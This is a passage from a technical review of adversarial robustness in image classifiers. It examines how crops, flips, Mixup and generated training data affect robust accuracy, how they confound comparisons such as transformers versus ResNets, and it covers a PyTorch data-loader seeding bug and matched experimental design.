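| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network, most successful attacks at 1/255 were close to pure bugs, but almost no successful attacks at 8/255 were. An augmentation could therefore improve robustness at 1/255 by removing weak spots peculiar to one network, while leaving the network just as dependent on fragile patterns. The main results of Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues come from the budgets where this could happen.

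Crawford and colleagues also tested the effect of applying the network's training augmentations (crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes) to an image after the attack. They made two sets of targeted adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255. They used ordinary PGD for the first. For the second, they deliberately produced bugs by adding a term to the attack's loss that rewarded leaving the other four networks' predictions correct.

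After random augmentation, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's chosen label, compared with 3.9% of the deliberate bugs. Most of the bugs (85.7%) went back to the correct label because they depended on an exact arrangement of pixel values that a small shift or rotation destroyed.

This result supports augmentation less than it may seem to, because it concerns altering an image after the attack, not training with augmentation, and there was no unaugmented network for comparison. The attacker also didn't know that the image would be altered, but one who did could have searched for changes that survive a shift. At 16/255, an attacker who wants to fool an ordinary network also has no reason to make bugs.

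The 95.1% figure may be more informative. Training with augmentation teaches a network to recognise a pattern after a small shift, and the network seems to recognise the attacker's pattern after a shift too. This fits the argument that shift invariance doesn't protect against an attacker who changes the patterns themselves.

Researchers have also studied the same distinction from the attacker's side, using transfer attacks. The attacker has no access to the target network, so they build adversarial examples on their own network, the surrogate, and hope these also fool the target. *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (2022) reports that standard mixing augmentation, such as CutMix with its usual labels, makes a surrogate's attacks transfer less well. Mixing helped only when the labels were another trained network's full set of predicted probabilities.

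*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) treats transfer as depending on how smooth the surrogate is and how closely its gradients match the target's. Its experiments vary the strength of four augmentations, including Mixup and CutMix, and measure gradient similarity to ordinarily trained targets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that networks trained with Mixup or CutMix were both rougher and easier to fool directly, so poor transfer from such a surrogate doesn't mean that the surrogate is robust. Mixing may create more weak spots peculiar to the individual network, which would explain both the poor transfer and the vulnerability to direct attack, but this is a guess until someone applies Crawford and colleagues' score to networks trained with and without mixing.

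### Flat minima

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the network's parameters barely raise the loss. Crawford and colleagues tested what flatness does for robustness by training a network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which minimises the loss after the worst small change to the parameters:

min over θ of [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ of the average loss at θ + Δ ]

This raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, and the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. At 8/255, robust accuracy stayed below 1%. The smallest L2 change needed to alter the network's features averaged 0.38, the same as with ordinary training, so flatness did not make the features less fragile. The average for an adversarially trained network was 1.61.

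Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that augmentation itself leads to flatter minima. Their starting point is that a small change δ to the input can have the same effect on the output as some small change Δ to the parameters:

f(x + δ; θ) = f(x; θ + Δ)

If augmented images fill a ball of radius γ around each original, a network that fits them all has a low loss throughout that ball. By the equation above, it must also have a low loss throughout a ball of parameters around θ. Yoo and Yoon prove that the radius of this second ball is at least γ times the smallest input sensitivity divided by the largest parameter sensitivity. On CIFAR-100 they measured these sensitivities as 0.20 and 52.56, so the guaranteed radius is only about 0.004γ.

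Crops and flips don't meet the theorem's condition because they turn a photograph into 162 separate images rather than a filled ball, and the nearest is usually a whole pixel's shift away. The theory also leaves out methods that change labels, such as Mixup. A final theorem bounds the error on a new kind of image, but the bound includes a term for how much the new images differ from the training images. If attacked images can be told apart from clean ones perfectly, this term alone reaches its maximum of 1, and the bound guarantees nothing.

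Yoo and Yoon tested more elaborate methods by training a WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 three times with each, without adversarial examples. PixMix mixes other pictures into the photograph, while DeepAugment and StyleAugment use image-to-image networks to change its appearance. The last column gives the loss after random changes to the parameters, so a lower value means a flatter loss surface.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 | Robust accuracy, L∞ 8/255 | Loss after parameter changes |
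|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.25% | 22.33% | 1.52% | 1.01 |
| AugMix | 95.60% | 29.32% | 0.43% | 0.52 |
| RandAugment | 95.77% | 23.70% | 0.14% | 0.46 |
| PixMix | 95.75% | 34.76% | 0.54% | 0.37 |
| DeepAugment | 80.92% | 8.93% | 0.00% | 0.71 |
| StyleAugment | 90.59% | 8.87% | 0.03% | 1.14 |

AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix produce at least some images very close to the originals, and all three gave flatter minima and better L2 robustness than plain training. But RandAugment's robustness gain came entirely from higher clean accuracy. With both RandAugment and plain training, about 25% of the images classified correctly before the attack were still classified correctly after it, compared with 31% for AugMix and 36% for PixMix.

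The L2 attack was also weak. It took 20 steps of length 0.0125, which can move an image at most 0.25, half the stated budget. This probably explains why plain training gave 22% robust accuracy at a budget where Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues' networks had less than 2%. In L∞, all five augmentations did slightly worse than plain training, but at 8/255 the differences are too small to mean much.

Flatness didn't reliably predict robustness either. By another of Yoo and Yoon's measures, DeepAugment gave the flattest minimum on CIFAR-10, yet the resulting model was among the least robust. On Tiny ImageNet, AugMix and PixMix gave flatter minima than plain training by all three measures, but lower robust accuracy under an L2 attack (38.9% and 36.4%, compared with 42.1%).

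## How augmentation distorts comparisons between robustness methods

Papers on robustness often compare methods under a single augmentation setting or use each method's usual setting. A single setting can hide an interaction between method and augmentation, and different settings confound their effects. Published experiments contain clear cases of both problems.

### A dataset built to hold robust features

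One explanation of adversarial examples is that they result from features of the training images. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain both robust features, which still predict the class under attack, and non-robust features, which do not. They built a version of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only the robust features. Networks trained on it in the ordinary way, without attacked images, had good robustness, so it seemed that the right data could make a network robust without adversarial training.

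Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt this dataset and tested it with AutoAttack. Each new image starts as a different picture or as random noise. Gradient descent then alters it until an adversarially trained network responds to it as it does to the original photograph x:

min over x′ of ‖ g(x) − g(x′) ‖₂

Here g is the adversarially trained network without its final layer. The new image x′ has the same label as x. Since g comes from a robust network, x′ should contain only the patterns that network uses.

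They then trained networks on the new images with five augmentation settings, keeping everything else the same. The perturbation budgets are 0.5 in L2 and 4/255 in L∞.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 | Robust accuracy, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Crops and flips | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
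| Crops, flips and colour jitter | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

If crops and flips made separate contributions to L2 robustness, we could add both gains to the unaugmented score:

8.24 + (14.23 − 8.24) + (18.83 − 8.24) = 24.82

In L2, the network trained with both crops and flips reached only 19.49%, 5.3 points less than adding their separate gains would give, so the two effects overlap. Flips added 6.0 points on their own but only 0.7 points once crops were present. In L∞, adding the gains would give 16.65%, but flips added nothing to crops. Multiplying the relative gains would give an even higher L2 score of 32.5%, so the overlap doesn't come from the choice to add percentages.

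Chance is unlikely to explain the 5.3-point shortfall. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues give a spread of ±0.55 points for a network trained on this dataset. If all four scores vary by that much, the standard error of the shortfall is 1.1 points. But the 0.7-point gain from adding flips to crops could easily be noise.

The overlap was barely visible in clean accuracy, where the effects of crops and flips were almost additive (82.2% predicted, 81.8% measured). The effects on robustness plausibly overlap because both operations remove the same weakness. A pattern that works only at exact pixel positions can fail after a shift or a reflection, so once crops have stopped a network from relying on it, flips have less to correct. Li and colleagues leave the explanation to later work.

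These figures bear on the claim that the dataset alone confers robustness. Tsilivis and colleagues claimed in 2022 that networks trained on the robust dataset aren't robust under L∞ AutoAttack. Li and colleagues point out that this test used no augmentation. In their ablation, leaving out crops and flips cut L∞ robust accuracy from 12.4% to 4.3%. The choice of attack is a more familiar source of disagreement, but replacing AutoAttack with 1,000 steps of PGD changed robust accuracy by only 2 points.

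The robust dataset does contribute something, because networks trained on it without augmentation had higher robust accuracy than networks trained on the original CIFAR-10 photographs with augmentation, which scored 0.00% at the same L∞ budget. But crops and flips added 8 points on the robust dataset and can't have added anything on the photographs, where the score with augmentation was zero. The 12.4% therefore comes from combining the robust dataset with augmentation. Anyone who claims that a dataset confers robustness needs to say which augmentation was used with it.

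Li and colleagues also found that robust features give little robustness under other ways of learning. Contrastive learning, for example, trains a network without labels to respond similarly to two augmented copies of the same picture. It gave 0.23% robust accuracy, compared with 3.52% for ordinary training on the same images. Augmentation is part of how contrastive learning works, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the learning method from the effect of the augmentation.

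### Removing one component at a time

The usual ablation removes one component at a time from a complete method, so it can miss an effect that two components share. On the robust dataset, adding flips without crops raises L2 robust accuracy by nearly three quarters, but flips look almost useless in the usual ablation because removing them while keeping crops lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points. The TASER ablation didn't include crops without flips, so we can't tell from it whether their effects overlap in adversarial training.

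Li and colleagues provide a clearer example. They tested whether attacks on the contrastive objective also fool a classifier built on the same network. Their default attack used augmented copies of the image and passed the network's responses through a projector, a small extra network that contrastive learning uses during training. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under four versions of the attack. Its accuracy without an attack was 78.51%.

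| | Augmentation in the attack | No augmentation in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| With projector | 70.31% | 70.21% |
| Without projector | 71.09% | 59.76% |

Removing either component from the default changes accuracy under attack by less than a point, but removing both lowers it by more than 10 points, because either one alone is enough to weaken the attack. Removing one at a time therefore makes both seem unimportant. All four versions are weak defenses anyway. An attack aimed at the classification loss left an accuracy of 0.78%.

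### When random crops repeat

A paper can also describe its augmentation wrongly without anyone noticing. The machine learning library PyTorch prepares training images in several parallel processes called workers. Each worker can start as a copy of the main program, including the state of the random number generator in NumPy, a separate numerical library. PyTorch gives its own generator a different seed, or starting value, in each worker, but it didn't do this for NumPy's until version 1.9, released in mid-2021. In earlier versions, if the workers started as copies, code that picked crops with NumPy used the same sequence of crops in every worker.

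A PyTorch forum user demonstrated this in *DataLoader workers generate the same random augmentations*. Every worker produced the same random changes in the same order, and the sequence repeated in the next epoch.

Tanel Pärnamaa publicised the problem in April 2021 as a bug in thousands of open-source projects, and PyTorch's own tutorial on custom datasets was among the examples. One response, *the quest for prng*, argues that the behaviour is a feature, not a bug. PyTorch's documentation provides a short function that fixes the problem by passing each worker's own seed to NumPy.

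Suri (2021), in *Reassessing adversarial training with fixed data augmentation*, tested how much the data loader fault affects robustness by adversarially training networks on CIFAR-10 with no augmentation, with the faulty loader, and with a repaired one. The attacks in training and evaluation had a perturbation limit of 8/255 for the L∞ networks and 1 for the L2 networks.

| Augmentation | Clean, L∞ training | Robust, L∞ | Clean, L2 training | Robust, L2 |
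|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.52% | 44.37% | 78.19% | 42.83% |
| Faulty | 86.32% | 51.40% | 80.56% | 51.14% |
| Repaired | 86.73% | 51.88% | 81.07% | 51.22% |

The repair raised all four scores by 0.1 to 0.5 points. The test was informal and had no repeat runs, and Suri acknowledges that the gains may be due to chance. On 10,000 test images, a score near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points, so the gains are too small to establish an effect.

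The faulty loader kept about 94% of the L∞ benefit of augmentation, probably because training code normally shuffles the images each epoch. The loader repeats the same sequence of crops every epoch, but an image that was 40th in a worker's queue, and got the 40th crop, will be somewhere else in the next epoch and get a different one. Over 200 epochs, each image still appears in roughly as many views as it would with a working loader. Without shuffling, the fault would be serious, because each image could get the same crop in every epoch.

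Even a small effect can change how methods rank. Suri notes that 0.4 points is sizeable compared with the differences researchers report on this benchmark. If one team's data loader had the fault and another's didn't, both papers would still describe random crops and flips, so readers couldn't tell that the training differed.

The choice of attack budget changed the apparent benefit of augmentation far more than the bug did. With the repaired loader, crops and flips added 7.5 points of robust accuracy at 8/255 but only 1.9 points when Suri attacked the same kind of network at 16/255. In ordinary training, they added 5.5 points of clean accuracy, but robust accuracy at 8/255 was zero with or without them.

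### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Each architecture tends to have its own customary training recipe, so comparisons between architectures often use unequal augmentation. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) criticised two earlier papers that had found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks. Those papers compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters to a transformer with about 86 million, and the networks had been trained under different conditions.

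Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs each. The two had almost the same clean accuracy (76.8% and 76.9%). At first, the researchers used each model's usual augmentation, which was RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix for the transformer and none of these for the ResNet.

Bai and colleagues then attacked both models with the Texture Patch Attack, which covers up to 10% of the image with four textured patches. The transformer kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet kept 19.7%. To find out whether augmentation explained the gap, they retrained the ResNet with every combination of the three methods. The table shows its accuracy under the patch attack.

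| Mixing method | Without RandAugment | With RandAugment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.7% | 24.3% |
| Mixup | 31.5% | 31.7% |
| CutMix | 49.1% | 52.4% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 39.8% | 48.6% |

With all three methods, the ResNet scored 48.6%, eliminating the transformer's 28-point lead. With only RandAugment and CutMix, the ResNet led by almost 5 points. CutMix made the biggest difference, as might be expected, because it trains the network on images that contain patches from other images.

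The effect of Mixup in the grid also depended on CutMix. Without RandAugment, Mixup raised accuracy by 11.8 points on its own but lowered it by 9.3 points when added to CutMix. An experiment with only one of these settings would have suggested the wrong conclusion about the other.

Bai and colleagues didn't run the patch attack on a transformer trained without strong augmentation, so one of the four combinations of architecture and augmentation is missing. The ResNet's 52.4% is also the best result from eight settings, whereas the transformer had only one. The experiment shows that the transformer's original lead depended on unequal augmentation, but it doesn't show that the ResNet is more robust.

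Another of their results still has this confound. Under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, the ordinarily trained transformer led 22.1% to 17.8%. They reported this result only for networks trained with their usual recipes, so the lead could come from the architecture or the augmentation.

Bai and colleagues adversarially trained a transformer and a ResNet against one-step attacks with an L∞ budget of 4/255, and giving both networks the same augmentation didn't work. When the transformer received its full augmentation from the start, its training collapsed, and its robust accuracy under five-step PGD was about 4%. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first 10 epochs raised that to about 44%. The ResNet's training also became unstable with the same augmentations and sometimes collapsed.

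The next table shows robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. The ResNet recipe uses no strong augmentation and a different optimiser. ReLU and GELU are activation functions, the non-linear operations between a network's layers. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, while GELU is smooth.

| Network | Activation | Recipe | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | ResNet | 32.3% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | ResNet | 40.3% |
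| DeiT-S | GELU | ResNet | 31.9% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | Transformer, with gradual augmentation | 40.3% |

Changing the ResNet's activation function, without strong augmentation, closed the transformer's original 8-point lead. The two networks then tied, including under AutoAttack, where both scored 35.5%. If both use GELU and the ResNet recipe, the ResNet leads by 8 points. If both use the transformer's augmentation, the ResNet may fail to train at all. Using one recipe for both networks therefore favours the network it was designed for. Tuning augmentation separately for each, with equal effort, is fairer.

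The same doubt applies to Singla and colleagues' comparison of two vision transformers with two ResNets on ImageNet. If the transformers were trained with stronger augmentation than the ResNets, their greater robustness might come from that rather than from their lower shift invariance.

Even with matched training, DeiT-S led the ResNet-50 by 5 to 10 points on corrupted, restyled and unusually difficult photographs, and Bai and colleagues concluded that its architecture was the main cause. But Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found no clear winner once they included ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) describes design changes that let convolutional networks do better than transformers on such images. So even a fair comparison of two networks can mislead readers about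 the families they belong to. These later results concern altered photographs and don't settle which family resists adversarial attacks better.

### A superposition experiment with fixed augmentation

Some researchers link adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The directions that represent the features can't then all be at right angles, so changing one feature disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best L2 attack on a simple linear network. To turn class j into class k, the attacker changes each input feature i in proportion to

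vᵢ · (vₖ − vⱼ)

where each v is the direction in which the network stores a feature or class. If the directions are at right angles, this is zero for every feature unrelated to the two classes. With superposition, unrelated features contribute as well, and many small contributions add up.

Stevinson and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, froze it, and inserted a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions before the ten class scores. A narrower bottleneck forces more superposition. At an L∞ budget of 0.01, the share of correct answers that stayed correct under a PGD attack fell from 81.8% with 10 dimensions to 61.7% with 2. They used five seeds, with the same frozen transformer and the same padded crops and flips at every width, so unequal augmentation can't explain the trend.

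However, the experiment used the same augmentation throughout, so it can't show whether the trend would be steeper, flatter or absent without crops and flips. Pretraining did affect a related result. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the ten classes similarly across seeds, but this consistency disappeared when the transformer was first trained on ImageNet.

Lost capacity could also explain the trend, since the narrowest bottleneck reduced clean accuracy from 81% to 54%. Stevinson and colleagues addressed this in an artificial task by fixing the width at 2 and raising the number of classes from 2 to 8. At a budget of 0.1, robust accuracy fell from 100% to 56%, while clean accuracy stayed above 99%.

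The attack on the CIFAR-10 networks may also have been weak. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the network with 10 dimensions kept 73% of its correct answers, while the ordinarily trained ResNet-18s of Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues had less than 2% robust accuracy.

### A matched design

The smallest experiment that can detect these problems has four conditions: the baseline and the new method, each with and without augmentation. The interaction is the new method's gain with augmentation minus its gain without:

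(new − baseline, with) − (new − baseline, without)

The TASER penalty helped without augmentation but hurt with crops and flips, a change of −16.1 points in its effect. A negative change means that augmentation shrinks a method's benefit or turns it into a loss.

Estimating the interaction between a method and augmentation takes four times as many runs as estimating the method's average gain to the same precision. Suppose retraining with a new seed changes robust accuracy by a standard deviation of s, and each condition has n seeds. The standard error is s/√n for the method's gain averaged over both augmentation settings, and 2s/√n for the interaction. With three seeds and s = 0.55 points, an interaction smaller than about 1.3 points can't be distinguished from noise.

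Each of the four conditions needs its own tuning, with the same number of trials. The best learning rate, penalty strength and training length can differ with and without augmentation, which is one possible reason for the TASER reversal. Tuning should use images held back from training, not the test images.

Comparing robustness methods may require more than two augmentation settings. In ordinary training, Mixup and CutMix improved robustness only when combined with classical augmentation, so a test of either should vary classical augmentation separately. A test of crops and flips needs all four combinations (neither, crops only, flips only, and both) to detect overlap between their effects, such as the overlap on the robust dataset.

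Researchers should report scores for both the final checkpoint and the best one, chosen on the held-out images. Adversarially trained networks overfit more without augmentation, so final scores alone exaggerate the benefit of augmentation. They can also make another method's benefit appear to depend on augmentation. A method that only reduces overfitting will look much more useful without augmentation than with it, and some of that difference should disappear at the best checkpoint.

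Researchers should test all the networks with the same strong attack, such as AutoAttack, at the same budget and on the same unaltered test images. For ordinarily trained networks, the budget should be small, such as 1/255 in L∞. Printing the crops from two workers before training starts also helps detect the seeding fault. Draws from independent workers should match about once in 162, whereas draws from workers with the fault match every time.

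With two methods and three seeds, the design takes 12 final training runs instead of 6, and twice the tuning. A team that can't do that much training can still run both methods with the same augmentation, tune each one, and limit its claim to that setting.

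## What removal costs and what could replace augmentation

If invariance does make a classifier somewhat less resistant to small pixel changes, a developer who removes crops and flips to regain that resistance loses variety in the training data, invariance to shifts and reflections, and some protection against overfitting. Clean accuracy may also fall, as it did by about 7 points in the TRADES ablation. Other methods can provide some of these benefits, but their drawbacks differ widely.

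### Resistance to shifts and rotations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied an attacker who can only rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. An attack has three parameters (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift), so the researchers could test a grid of 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 combinations on every image. They counted an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all 775.

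The table shows accuracy for ResNets trained without pixel attacks. Standard training includes random crops.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Worst shift | Worst shift and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 66.2% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | No crops | 90.3% | 46.1% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random shifts and rotations | 90.0% | 79.0% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 91.3% | 83.0% | 69.2% |
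| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 60.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | No crops | 70.8% | 45.2% | 16.5% |
| ImageNet | Random shifts and rotations | 66.0% | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 76.1% | 61.2% | 52.8% |

Removing crops lowered accuracy under the worst shift by 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, far more than it lowered clean accuracy. The paper describes these runs in one place as having no random crops and in another as having no augmentation, so the networks may also have trained without flips.

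Some of the errors could occur because a shift pushes part of the object out of the picture. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to every image, wide enough to keep the whole image in view after a shift, and retrained the networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst shift rose to 83.4% for the standard network, which was trained with crops, but only to 47.9% for the network trained without them. Lost content therefore explains many of the standard network's errors but almost none of the other network's, because that network's predictions depend on where the object is.

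This weakness matters even without an attacker, because cameras don't centre objects perfectly. When the shifts were random instead of worst-case, the standard CIFAR-10 network scored 88.5% and the one trained without crops scored 82.0%.

Adversarial training against pixel changes doesn't make up for removing augmentation. An L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had 6.0% accuracy under the worst combination of shift and rotation. On MNIST, accuracy under the worst such combination was 1.2% with L∞ training, compared with 26.0% with ordinary training.

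### How much protection augmentation gives

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that training with random shifts and rotations gives relatively little protection against the worst case. Their figures support this for ImageNet, where accuracy rose by 1.5 points, but not for CIFAR-10, where it rose by 56 points.

The ImageNet network also lost 10 points of clean accuracy. It did better on randomly shifted and rotated images (68.6%) than on unmodified ones (66.0%), possibly because it had adapted to the black corners that rotation leaves. The choice of filling does affect what a network learns. A CIFAR-10 network trained with black filling scored 59.9% when the attacker also filled the gaps with black, but 40.6% when the attacker filled them with a reflection of the image. Alternating between the two during training gave 57.0% against black filling and 52.6% against reflection.

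Their stronger remedy, worst-of-ten training, draws ten random transformations of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Compared with random augmentation, it raised accuracy under the worst combination of transformations by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, and it avoided the loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet. It is about six times slower than ordinary training because the network must process ten versions of each image before every update.

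A second remedy is to have the network classify several randomly shifted and rotated copies of the image at test time and take the most common answer. Combined with worst-of-ten training, this voting raised accuracy under the worst combination of shift and rotation to 81.5% on CIFAR-10 (using a slightly wider range of transformations in training) and 56.5% on ImageNet. Voting suits only networks that already classify such copies accurately. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, it lowered clean accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4%.

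Anyone repeating these measurements needs to search a grid of angles and shifts. A 200-step gradient attack on the angle and shift left the standard CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy, while ten random guesses reduced it to 20.1% and the full grid to 2.8%. The gradient attack is weaker because the loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the attack stops at a nearby one.

### Classes that strong crops harm

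Average accuracy can hide losses in particular classes. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) examined random resized cropping, the usual method on ImageNet, which picks a random rectangle and stretches it to a fixed size. At the standard setting, the rectangle covers 8% to 100% of the image, so these crops are far harsher than the padded crops used on CIFAR-10.

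They trained ResNet-50s with different minimum crop sizes and identified the 50 classes that lost the most accuracy when the minimum was 8%. The table shows clean accuracy.

| Augmentation | All classes | 50 worst-hit classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong crops (8% minimum) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild crops (60% minimum) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| Strong crops, except for classes they harm | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
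| Strong crops, adjusted for 50 confusing classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The third row follows an earlier proposal by Balestriero and colleagues to switch off augmentation for every class it harms. Switching it off left the worst-hit classes 11 points less accurate than they were with strong crops.

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the failure to overlapping labels. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but keeps the label "car". The network learns to label wheels as cars, and accuracy on the "wheel" class falls. Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped doesn't help, because the misleading images come from the car photographs. It probably makes things worse, since close-ups of wheels then appear mostly under the label "car".

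The remedy is therefore to weaken the crops for "car". Kirichenko and colleagues chose the 50 classes where strong crops had most increased the number of images the network wrongly assigned to the class. For each one, they used the crop strength that produced the fewest errors, counting both these images and the class's own images that the network missed. This recovered 2.4 points for the worst-hit classes and lost 0.1 points overall.

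Part of the apparent harm comes from the labels. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for instance, and gives only one label to photographs that show several objects. When the researchers accepted any label that human annotators had judged correct, the average loss in the 50 worst-hit classes fell from 5 points to 1, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. A 4-point loss is only two images, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class.

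These results all concern clean accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues didn't attack the networks, so their findings don't support the claim that crops make a network easier to fool. The findings are a reason to adjust crop strength by class, but they give little reason to remove crops altogether. Even making crops milder lowered accuracy on the other 950 classes by 2.5 points, while raising it on the worst-hit classes by 5.

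### Training on generated images

Images from a generator are a more direct substitute for the variety that crops and flips supply. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, used generators trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, so no outside images entered the process:

1. Draw 5 million images from the generator.
2. Score them with an ordinary classifier that has 95.7% clean accuracy, and keep the 100,000 highest-scoring images for each class.
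3. Label the images with a classifier trained on the original photographs.
4. Fill each training batch with three original photographs for every seven generated images.
5. Attack the whole batch and update the network with TRADES, as usual.

Images from a diffusion model raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 54.44% to 60.73%. The same network gained only about 1.5 points from a GAN's images and 1 point from those of a third type of generator. On the larger WideResNet-70-16, diffusion images raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 63.58%, and adding CutMix raised it to 64.20%. On the smaller network, adding CutMix improved clean accuracy but not robust accuracy.

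A generator trained only on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier can still help, but only if its design and training favour realistic images, which adds something the classifier wouldn't have learned from the photographs alone. In the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues, a generator trained on the same data as the classifier couldn't help.

To test how new the images were, Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images from each method and found each one's nearest neighbour among the training photographs, the test photographs and the other images from that method. For CutMix, the nearest neighbour was a training photograph 84% of the time and a test photograph 4% of the time. For the diffusion model, it was 22% and 20%, so its images were nearest to a photograph the generator had not trained on almost as often as to one it had. Real photographs from outside CIFAR-10 were also evenly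 split, at 30% and 29%.

Half a million real photographs still gave the smaller network 2.3 points more robust accuracy than a million generated images did, although someone has to collect and label the photographs.

### How many generated images it takes

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) repeated this approach with a newer diffusion model in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. The diffusion model generates each image for a chosen class, so no classifier is needed to label it. The next table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs. Every model was trained with crops and flips.

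| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting shrank as the number of images grew and had disappeared by 500,000. Generated data therefore replaces both the regularisation and the variety that augmentation provides. Each epoch contained 50,000 images regardless of the collection's size, so none of the gain in the table came from more training steps.

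Adding generated images also made longer training worthwhile. Without them, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy by 1.4 points. With 20 million generated images, robust accuracy at the end of training rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400.

Image quality also matters. When the diffusion model made each image in 5 steps instead of 20, the images looked much less like CIFAR-10, and training on a million of them gave 57.78% robust accuracy instead of 63.35%.

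### Whether crops and flips still matter with millions of images

Wang and colleagues compared crops and flips with five stronger augmentations, using a million generated images each time.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Cutout | 91.25% | 63.30% |
| IDBH | 91.08% | 63.24% |
| RandAugment | 91.14% | 63.12% |
| AutoAugment | 91.23% | 62.86% |
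| CutMix | 91.08% | 62.81% |

None of the stronger methods did better than crops and flips, although CutMix and IDBH had been clearly better on the original photographs alone. Five repeats of the first run varied by only about 0.12 points, so the half-point deficits of AutoAugment and CutMix are probably real, but the other differences could be noise. Stronger augmentation seems to help little once a network has a million extra images.

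Wang and colleagues write that "No augmentation outperforms common augmentation", meaning that none of the methods they tried beat crops and flips, not that training without augmentation works best. The comparison doesn't include a run with no augmentation, so it doesn't test whether crops and flips still help in this setting.

In these 400-epoch runs, each generated image appeared about 14 times and each original photograph about 120 times. In the largest run by Wang and colleagues, with 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, each generated image appeared fewer than two times on average and each original about 400 times. Crops and flips can add hardly any variety to an image that appears only once or twice, but they can still vary the originals, which made up a fifth of each batch. Removing augmentation should therefore reduce robust accuracy much less than it does in training on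 the 50,000 photographs alone, but the loss of shift invariance could be just as large.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained one network entirely on generated images. It reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy. The network saw each image only once, so extra views of an image can't have mattered in that run. The experiments varied network size and the number and quality of the images, but not the augmentation, so they don't show whether invariance helped or hurt.

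### The highest scores on CIFAR-10

The largest network from Wang and colleagues, a WideResNet-70-16, had 70.69% robust accuracy at the usual L∞ budget. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to 73.71% in 2024, with 93.68% clean accuracy, though later models may have passed this. They trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different images from three generators. Each batch contained one original photograph for every seven generated images. They used TRADES with β = 5, a ten-step training attack, weight averaging and slightly softened labels.

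This recipe took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The cost comes partly from the attack. An ordinary training step costs about as much as three forward passes, one to compute the output and the equivalent of two to update the network. A TRADES step costs about 27:

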